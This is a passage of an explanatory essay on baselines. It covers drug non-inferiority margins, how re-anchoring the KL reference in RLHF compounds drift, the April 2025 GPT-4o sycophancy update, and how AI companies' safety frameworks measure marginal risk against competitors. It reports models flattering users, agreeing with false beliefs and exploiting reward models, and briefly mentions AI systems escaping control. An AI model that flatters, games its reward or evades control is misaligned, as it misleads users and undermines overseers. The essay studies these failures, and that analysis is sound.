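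The EMA has the opposite concern, that a margin set as a fixed fraction of a large effect can be too generous. In the example, a drug that cures 55% of patients keeps half of the first drug's advantage but leaves 15 more patients in every 100 uncured. The EMA therefore wants companies that claim relative efficacy to explain why patients would accept the loss. It also doesn't let them use an expected gain in safety or convenience to justify a wider margin in advance.

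Published trials often don't meet these standards. *Non-inferiority trials* (2016), a review of reporting in major medical journals, found that more than half of the articles gave no justification for their margin, and that very few mentioned preserving the standard treatment's effect. EMA's consultation on its draft guideline closed in May 2026, and EMA still listed it as a draft in August.

### When the placebo result is out of date

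Regulators can set a floor of 55% only because someone once measured how patients do without the drug. A placebo group is close to a never-deployed baseline, which hardly anyone has for a social media feed. People also agree that a cure is better than no cure, but not on which political opinions a feed should leave its users with. And each trial recruits new patients, most of them unchanged by earlier drugs, while a new feed's users have often used other feeds.

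But the anchor holds only if the comparator's advantage over placebo has not changed since the old trials. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It can fail because bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, or because general care improves and more patients recover without the drug. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* calls a decline in the comparator's advantage "placebo creep".

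Suppose care has improved and placebo would now cure 60% of patients, while the first drug still cures 70% and its successors cure as many as before. The floor of 55% is now below placebo, and the third successor, which passed with 58%, is worse than no drug. A non-inferiority trial wouldn't reveal this, because it has no placebo group. EMA expects companies to check the comparator's results against those in earlier trials, which would expose a drug that had stopped working. That check might not reveal the problem here, because the first drug's cure rate hasn't changed.

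Requiring a new drug to keep a fraction of the old effect gives some protection if that effect has since shrunk. If the first drug used to beat placebo by 30 points and a new drug may be at most 15 points worse than the first, the new drug still beats placebo as long as the first drug's advantage today is more than 15 points. EMA recommends preserving a fraction largely for this reason. In its worked example, old trials put the comparator's advantage over placebo between 10 and 16 points. To keep 60% of the lower figure, a new drug may be at most 4 points worse than the comparator, so it still beats placebo as long as the comparator's true advantage is more than 4 points.

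A more direct solution is to test against placebo again, in a trial that compares the new drug, the comparator and a placebo. The EMA considers this the best design scientifically, and thinks it may be justified when a disease is short-lived or progresses slowly and a limited time on placebo does no lasting harm. Doctors can't give only a placebo to patients who would die without treatment, so regulators have to keep relying on the old trials for the most serious illnesses.

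## Language models trained and tested against their previous version

Unlike a drug regulator, a company that develops a language model can store the original and run it again at any time. This makes a fixed baseline easy to keep, and developers use one in much of their training. But some now replace the baseline with newer versions of the model as training goes on, and a company deciding whether to release an update may mainly compare it with the version people already use.

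### A penalty for leaving the reference model

A language model gives every possible reply to a prompt some probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies earn more reward. The reward model learned from the original language model's replies, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it becomes less reliable as training moves the language model away from the original. Developers therefore usually maximise

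average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(new, reference) = Σ new(y) log( new(y) / reference(y) )

The sum runs over every reply y, and β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reference model is the baseline, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports that developers almost always use the model as it was just before reinforcement learning began.

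*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best new model for a single prompt. Write π(y) for the new probability of reply y, ref(y) for its probability under the reference model and r(y) for its reward. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β( log π(y) − log ref(y) + 1 ) + λ = 0

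Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Once the model has reached this point, more training against the same reference changes nothing.

Now suppose the developers make the new model the reference and train again with the same reward. The same factor applies a second time. After K rounds,

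π(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp( K r(y)/β ) = ref(y) × exp( r(y) / (β/K) )

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that K rounds of re-anchoring end in the same place as one round with a penalty of β/K. Ten rounds therefore reduce the effective penalty for moving away from the original model by a factor of ten, even though the developers never change β.

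*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On that interpretation, re-anchoring with the same reward counts the same evidence K times.

### Ten rounds of slight flattery

Suppose a model gives a flattering reply to a question 10% of the time and an honest one otherwise. The reward model scores the flattering reply slightly higher, and the difference in scores divided by β is 0.5. Each round then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.5, or about 1.65, starting from odds of 1 to 9. Divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

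| Round | Probability of flattery | Divergence from previous model | Sum of divergences so far | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.031 | 0.122 | 0.687 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 0.210 | 1.958 |

Re-anchoring raises flattery to 94%, though no single round moves the model by more than about 0.031 nats. With a fixed reference, flattery would have stayed at 15% however long training went on. The steps in the feed example were additive, but each round here multiplies the odds of flattery, so the same preference for flattery adds 5 percentage points in the first round and 12 in the fifth.

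A running total doesn't catch this drift either. For the feed, adding up the changes worked as well as comparing each release with the original. Here the ten divergences add up to 0.21 nats, about a ninth of the 1.96 nats between the final model and the original. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size of the change. Ten equal steps in one direction therefore produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step, but the ten separate divergences add up to only ten times as much. An engineer who limited the total to 0.25 nats would approve all ten rounds.

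The engineer could instead add up the changes in log-odds, which accumulate correctly (0.5 per round, 5 in total), but would need to know in advance to track flattery. It is simpler to keep the original model and measure the divergence from it directly.

### Why developers move the reference model

The main reason for re-anchoring is that a fixed reference eventually limits how much more the model can learn. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model at the chip company NVIDIA for much longer than usual. As training progressed, the penalty came to dominate and the model hardly changed. When its scores stalled or fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. In one case, continuing without a reset led to a sharp drop in scores on programming problems, and a reset restored progress.

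By the end, the model had improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. It's hard to say how much of this came from moving the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of recent updates, and the researchers often changed the data, the reward or the length of the replies at the same time. They monitored the divergence from the reference in use, but give no figure in the text for how far the finished model had moved from the original.

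*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which makes 26 rounds. If each round had reached its exact optimum, the whole run would have been equivalent to one with a penalty 26 times weaker. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the effect was probably smaller. Over the run, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

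Other developers move the reference in smaller steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes TR-DPO, which learns directly from pairs of replies and regularly blends a fraction of the current model into the reference. The reference then trails behind the model instead of jumping to it. *ARMOR* (2026) compares resets every 80, 120 and 160 steps with no resets, and finds that all three schedules reach a higher peak.

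Re-anchoring makes sense when the reward is trustworthy. NVIDIA and DeepSeek mostly rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, and it isn't a problem if a model drifts a long way towards correct answers. Rewards based on human-style preferences are less reliable. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 steps of a later, 1,700-step stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers didn't want.

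### Two experiments that measured the distance

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a reward that models can exploit. They trained models to summarise online posts, using one reward model for training and a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
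|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also checked the β/K formula, under which a run with β = 0.3 and five resets should earn about the same training reward as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. The training rewards were roughly equal, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. For the smallest Pythia model, they also measured divergence from the initial model, and no fixed penalty they tried did as well as resets.

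The formula predicts a model's final training reward, but two models with the same training reward can differ in quality. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training within each round leads the model to regions where the reward model is more accurate. Their result is the best evidence that re-anchoring can improve more than speed. In their experiments on following general instructions, however, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for the other two.

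Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, got a much worse result from continuing with the latest model. They ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preferences for each round, again from a gold reward model. Some runs restarted from the original language model each round, while others continued from the previous round's model and penalised divergence only from that model. In the continuing runs, divergence compounded, so later rounds began far from the original. These runs exploited the reward model in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from the original was the most reliable method, although it lost any gains that further training might have brought.

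The size of the penalty may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, though they also differ in many other ways. Ackermann and colleagues tried values of β between 0.2 and 0.5 with resets, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, so a single round could move their model far from its reference. Moving the reference is riskier when the new one may be bad. *ARMOR*'s experiments are consistent with this, since training that started from an anchor whose performance had already dropped did bring improvement, but never reached the level of training that started from a good anchor.

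*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises against resetting the reference when it is meant to preserve the original model's abilities. It describes a failure in which the reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, while divergence from the original grows and scores on separate tests fall. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier. A reset would also hide the divergence, because the measured value returns to zero when the current model becomes the reference.

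### When the reward favours agreement

The flattery example assumes that the reward model prefers flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models prefer sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions, had the user suggest a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

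On those prompts, a large minority of the set, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophantic agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, the same procedure made agreement less common. Across the whole set, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before that training.

Shapira and colleagues also show that whether a model becomes more or less sycophantic can change as training gets stronger, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can come to outweigh many with low rewards. Ten rounds of training are equivalent to one much stronger round, so a model might become less sycophantic at first and more so later.

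For example, suppose 90% of replies are corrections with a reward (divided by β) of 0.5, 9% are clumsy agreement with a reward of 0, and 1% are charming agreement with a reward of 1. Agreement falls from 10% of replies to 7% after the first round and 6% after the second. It then rises to 13% after the fifth round and 62% after the tenth, when nearly all of it is charming. A reviewer who tested only the first two rounds would conclude that the training was fixing the problem.

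### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed.

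The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

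OpenAI runs updates on fixed sets of test questions, checks them for dangerous behaviour and has experts spend time talking to them. Finally, it runs A/B tests, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. The A/B tests are the most direct comparison with the existing model, and the new version did well in them. It also did well on the fixed tests. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked it and went ahead with the update.

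None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update, because thumbs-up ratings were part of both the new reward and the evidence that the update was an improvement. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the added flattery will then improve the model's results on a test based on those ratings. A comparison with the original GPT-4o from May 2024 would have had the same flaw if it had used the same ratings.

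The baseline therefore explains only part of the failure. The change was large enough that OpenAI saw it within days of release, when staff looked at how people were using the model, but OpenAI had lacked a measure of the right thing.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI says it often tests many small adjustments to training independently, then evaluates a single model that combines them. In the April update, each change "had looked beneficial individually", but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

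The flattery example shows how this can happen even if the changes don't interfere with each other. Suppose four changes each multiply the odds of flattery by 1.65, so that each one tested alone raises flattery from 10% to about 15%. A reviewer who adds up the four increases will expect about 32%, but all four together multiply the odds by about 7.4, and flattery reaches 45%. The changes at OpenAI probably did interfere, since the company thinks they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If so, testing changes one at a time is even less informative.

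Effects can accumulate within a single update as well as over successive ones. Each change passes a comparison with the same existing model, and the developers then adopt all the changes at once. OpenAI did test the combined model, but such a test helps only if it measures the effect that the changes share.

### What the rollback restored

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Going back was the right decision because hundreds of millions of people had used the previous version without a comparable outcry, and returning to it quickly did less harm than leaving the new one in place while engineers looked for a better fix.

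But a rollback treats the previous version's behaviour as acceptable, and nobody had shown that it was. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the April update, so the version it restored hadn't passed one either. OpenAI described the restored model's replies as "more balanced", which only compares them with those of the model it had just withdrawn.

Some evidence suggests that the problem predated the update. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, discusses press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says that this had been going on for a while before the update made it much worse. These reports are anecdotes, and the commentary treats the frequency of such cases as an open question. They still count against the idea that the rollback ended the problem.

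OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the earlier updates had also made the model slightly more agreeable, each version could have looked fine compared with the one before. The two accounts don't say whether the earlier updates had this effect. OpenAI could find out by giving every version the same prompts. The results would show how far GPT-4o had drifted since May 2024, but not whether the first version was already too agreeable.

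### Tests that need no earlier model

Researchers can measure sycophancy without comparing two versions of a model. Shapira and colleagues describe how most studies ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a sign of what the user believes. The user might suggest a wrong answer, or challenge a right one by asking whether the model is sure. If the model answers the neutral question correctly but drops that answer under pressure, it is sycophantic, even if earlier versions did the same.

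The baseline is the model's own behaviour without the pressure, so the test misses flattery that doesn't depend on a cue. A model that praises every business plan equally, whoever wrote it, would show no difference between the two prompts.

Developers can also train on this comparison. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) rewards a model for choosing an answer as often under pressure as without it. A model can bring the two rates together by resisting users more, or by giving the wrong answer more often when nobody has suggested it. To prevent the second, the method includes an optional penalty for changing the model's answers to neutral questions from what they were before training. The experiments didn't use this penalty because the test picked the suggested wrong answers at random and the neutral questions gave no hint of them, so the model couldn't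 learn to favour those particular answers.

Shapira and colleagues propose a different remedy, which again uses an earlier model as the baseline. They subtract just enough reward from agreeing replies that training leaves the model no more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the flattery example, this would hold flattery at 10% in every round, even with re-anchoring, because the method tolerates no increase. But if the developers first applied it after the tenth round, flattery could stay at 94%. The method also needs software to detect agreement, and they warn that any such detector will make errors that training may exploit. They have proved that the correction is the smallest one that works, but haven't tested it in a full training run.

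After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user ratings were good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to its expert testers' impressions, and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI did not specify in either account what score would block a release. If a new version only has to be no more sycophantic than the current one, within measurement error, then the restored GPT-4o passes by definition and each later version can be slightly worse than the last. A fixed limit on how often a model may abandon a correct answer under pressure would also apply to the restored version.

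## Marginal risk in the safety frameworks of AI companies

AI companies also need a baseline to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. In several of these frameworks, the required safeguards now depend partly on what the company's competitors have released.

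Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define absolute risk as the total amount of risk, and marginal risk as a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) think marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to estimate absolute risk. It is simpler to give one group of volunteers the model and another only the baseline tools, and see which gets further on a practice task.

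A company can use its own previous model as a baseline. This is a prior-policy baseline, like the one in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update. A competitor's model is a status-quo baseline, because it takes as given whatever others have already made available. A company can also use the technology of a past year, which stays fixed, or human performance. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, Meta compares its models with human experts on professional hacking challenges. This comparison tests whether a model could stand in for a scarce expert, but it doesn't measure how much danger the model adds when other models are already available.

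Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. They want companies to state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

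### Ten models that each add a little

Suppose that without AI, the chance of a large biological attack is 1% each year. Over several years, companies release ten models, and each raises that chance half a percentage point above its level with the best earlier model. Every company accepts a marginal risk of up to 1 percentage point.

Against a post-AI baseline, each model adds 0.5 points and passes, and the yearly chance of an attack reaches 6%. Against a pre-AI baseline, the third model adds 1.5 points and fails.

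The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called this "risk creep" in a 2025 report. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that set these baselines. The ten steps can come from ten different companies, and then no company would find the total by adding up its own releases.

Suppose an eleventh company builds a model that is no more useful to attackers than the tenth. Against a pre-AI baseline, it adds 5 points and fails badly. But attackers can already use the tenth model, so if the eleventh company holds its own model back, the chance of an attack stays at 6% and the model's benefits are lost.

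### The case for letting the baseline move

According to the Forum, a fixed date could handicap developers whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and a company may be unable to keep to it for long without industry-wide or international standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

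This argument works only if the other models are beyond the company's control. Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The same test applied in the Columbia River example, where the answer depended on whether the agent was one agency or the whole government. A single AI company can't avoid the risk from its competitors, but all the companies together can, and so can a government that regulates them. If ten companies each treat the other nine as fixed, each may be right that it adds little risk, even though together they account for the entire increase.

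A fixed-date baseline also fails to account for changes that have nothing to do with AI. If equipment for making DNA gets cheaper, attackers become more dangerous with or without a chatbot, but a comparison with the world of 2023 would attribute the added danger to the newest model. A fairly easy solution is to hold only the AI at the baseline date. The company then compares today's world, including the new model, with today's world as it would be without that model or its recent predecessors, so the cheaper equipment is present in both.

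Standards don't have to fall when the baseline moves. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If some new systems are safer, the standard gets stricter. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

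### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework*. As Fortune (2025) reported, the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

The new section covers cases where another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after rigorously confirming that the other developer has done this. It also has to judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

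OpenAI included the promise to stay more protective in order to avoid a race to the bottom. But if the least careful developer weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI can weaken its own and still be slightly more protective. The condition about overall risk is a better limit, but the word "meaningfully" allows some increase in risk, so OpenAI could make a series of small reductions in its safeguards that each meet the condition.

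### When matching a competitor leaves the total unchanged

Weaker safeguards can increase the overall risk of misuse even when a competitor's model is already riskier. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the risk to stay the same: attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

To see how much these conditions matter, suppose a company's safeguards stop 95% of attackers, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60%. The company then lowers its own protection to 65%, which is still better than the competitor's.

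| What attackers do | Attackers who get help before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All use the competitor's model | 40% | 40% |
| Half use each model | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| All try both models | 43% | 61% |

(The last row assumes that the two sets of safeguards fail independently.)

Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions. Attackers may choose a famous model because they haven't heard of a more dangerous one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but a model that people have to run on their own computers takes more skill and equipment. They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

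Accidents don't depend on attackers. If a chatbot gives bad health advice or assists a suicide attempt, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company harms more people. The risk of losing control of AI systems can also grow with the number of systems. In Williams and colleagues' example, one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second such model could double that chance. The combined chance is 1.99% if the risks are independent, and lower if both models would fail for the same reason. But models that escaped might make each other more dangerous.

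A company also has to know what its competitor has done. It can wrongly lower its safeguards if it overestimates a rival's capabilities, perhaps because the rival exaggerated them, or if it doesn't know about protections the rival keeps secret. Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Developers have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps, but competitive pressure gives them a reason to believe whatever lets them spend less on safeguards.

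### The frameworks in 2026

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks, all from Forum members, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. Some references were slight. Amazon's framework, for example, considered only whether a model helped attackers more than other public research or existing tools, which might include other models.

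Four of the six companies have since published new documents. Meta's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) date from April 2026, and Anthropic's current policy dates from July. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

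| Company | Baseline for judging how dangerous a model is | Role of competitors' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 (for novel chemical and biological weapons) | Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to the risk from others |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 (for helping novices make known biological and chemical weapons) | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under the conditions above |
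| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI (for misuse) | Weak safeguards on similar public models count in favour of release |
| Meta | Existing tools without general-purpose AI (for choosing which catastrophes to cover) | The highest risk tier partly depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack |

All four companies therefore use something close to a pre-AI baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, competitors matter mainly later, when the company decides which safeguards are enough. This is better than using a post-AI baseline throughout, because the company still has to recognise that the model is dangerous. But the choice of safeguards determines how well the public is protected.

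The pre-AI baselines also differ. OpenAI fixes all tools at their 2021 level, so its comparison is open to the objection about cheaper DNA equipment. The other three fix or remove only the AI. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so any help it could give an attacker is part of Anthropic's baseline but not OpenAI's.

### Meta's move to a pre-AI baseline

In Meta's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reached the "critical" threshold if an attack scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because the attack could go ahead with the other one.

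Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some places would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

Meta's current framework mostly avoids this. A model now counts as "high" risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which can be true of several models at once. The old wording remains only as one of two ways to reach the critical tier.

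Meta also changed what it means by a "net new" danger. The Forum described the 2025 version as covering outcomes that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. The new version covers outcomes that people can't achieve without general-purpose AI. Alaga and Chen had worried about companies shifting towards post-AI baselines, but on this point Meta has moved towards a pre-AI baseline.

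### Anthropic's change of commitment

Anthropic moved away from a promise about absolute risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

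In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

The new policy regulates how Anthropic may use marginal risk. If the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on its small share of that risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal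 risk is small.

These rules make it harder to rely on a competitor's conduct without anyone noticing. The Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic had also committed to keeping more conservative safeguards than the competitor in question, but the 2026 rules on marginal risk don't repeat that commitment.

Competitors can also cause Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If all developers of highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own models if necessary. If it is clearly ahead of everyone, it will wait until it can make such an argument itself, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these commitments apply.

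### Google DeepMind's use of other companies' models

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework suggested that the company's adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that the company removed this line in September 2025. The current framework still says that some safeguards reduce risk to society effectively only if the whole industry adopts them.

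When Google DeepMind considers other public models, its example is a non-Google model. This matters because the most dangerous model already available might be Google's own last release, and a post-AI baseline that included it would let Google justify its next step by what it had already done.

The framework also treats AI differently if it can speed up or automate AI research. For these models, it doesn't list competitors' safeguards among the considerations for accepting the remaining risk of deployment, which fits Williams and colleagues' view that loss-of-control risks are especially likely to add up. But Google DeepMind may accept a lower level of security against theft than it recommends if other developers apply that same level to similar models.

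### Comparing a new version with the last one tested

Companies update their models often and can't repeat every test each time. Google DeepMind compares later versions with the last one that went through a full assessment, which may not be the last one released. Small improvements therefore add up until they are large enough to require new tests. Under a similar rule, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis between its regular reports when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. Both rules prevent the kind of ratchet in the feed example.

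Meta's rule offers less protection. It presumes that a "non-material" modification keeps the risk rating of the underlying model, even if the modification increases dangerous capabilities. Several such modifications could together amount to a material one. Meta promises to update its published report when a change in circumstances materially alters the earlier assessment, but this depends on someone noticing the cumulative change.

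Anthropic also needs a baseline for the pace of AI progress, because it has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for progress to double compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant.

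This test can miss a large effect that other changes cancel out, as a status-quo baseline did when the feed's users began to tire of politics. Anthropic's choice of baseline makes sense for its stated purpose of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement, because steady progress is weaker evidence that an acceleration is coming. It would be the wrong baseline for measuring how much AI contributes to AI research.

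### What the rules require and what the evidence shows

Williams and colleagues think the EU's AI Act is ambiguous about whether companies may assess marginal risk relative to competitors. In their reading, Commitment 6 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow companies to compare their models with openly available ones when assessing security risks, such as the theft of a model. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks. The distinction makes some sense, because guarding a model against theft achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one.

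None of these analyses shows that total risk has gradually risen. The Forum and Williams and colleagues explain how it could happen but give no figures for how much risk has grown, and Alaga and Chen also present it as a possibility. Williams and colleagues cite no case in which a company has lowered its safeguards because of a competitor. The ten-model example shows that small increases can add up, but real increases might be smaller, and better defences might offset them.

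Measuring the growth directly would require estimates of absolute risk at two dates, and companies use marginal risk largely because such estimates are hard to make. A more practical approach would be to run the same tests on every major model, against the same pre-AI baseline, and publish the results as a series. A threshold alone can't show the growth, because two models above the same threshold may differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

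Anthropic's new risk reports could supply part of such a record. The company has committed to publishing one every three to six months, analyzing the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. If its methods stay comparable, readers can compare each new report with the first one as well as the previous one. They would still need similar reports from other developers to estimate the total risk.
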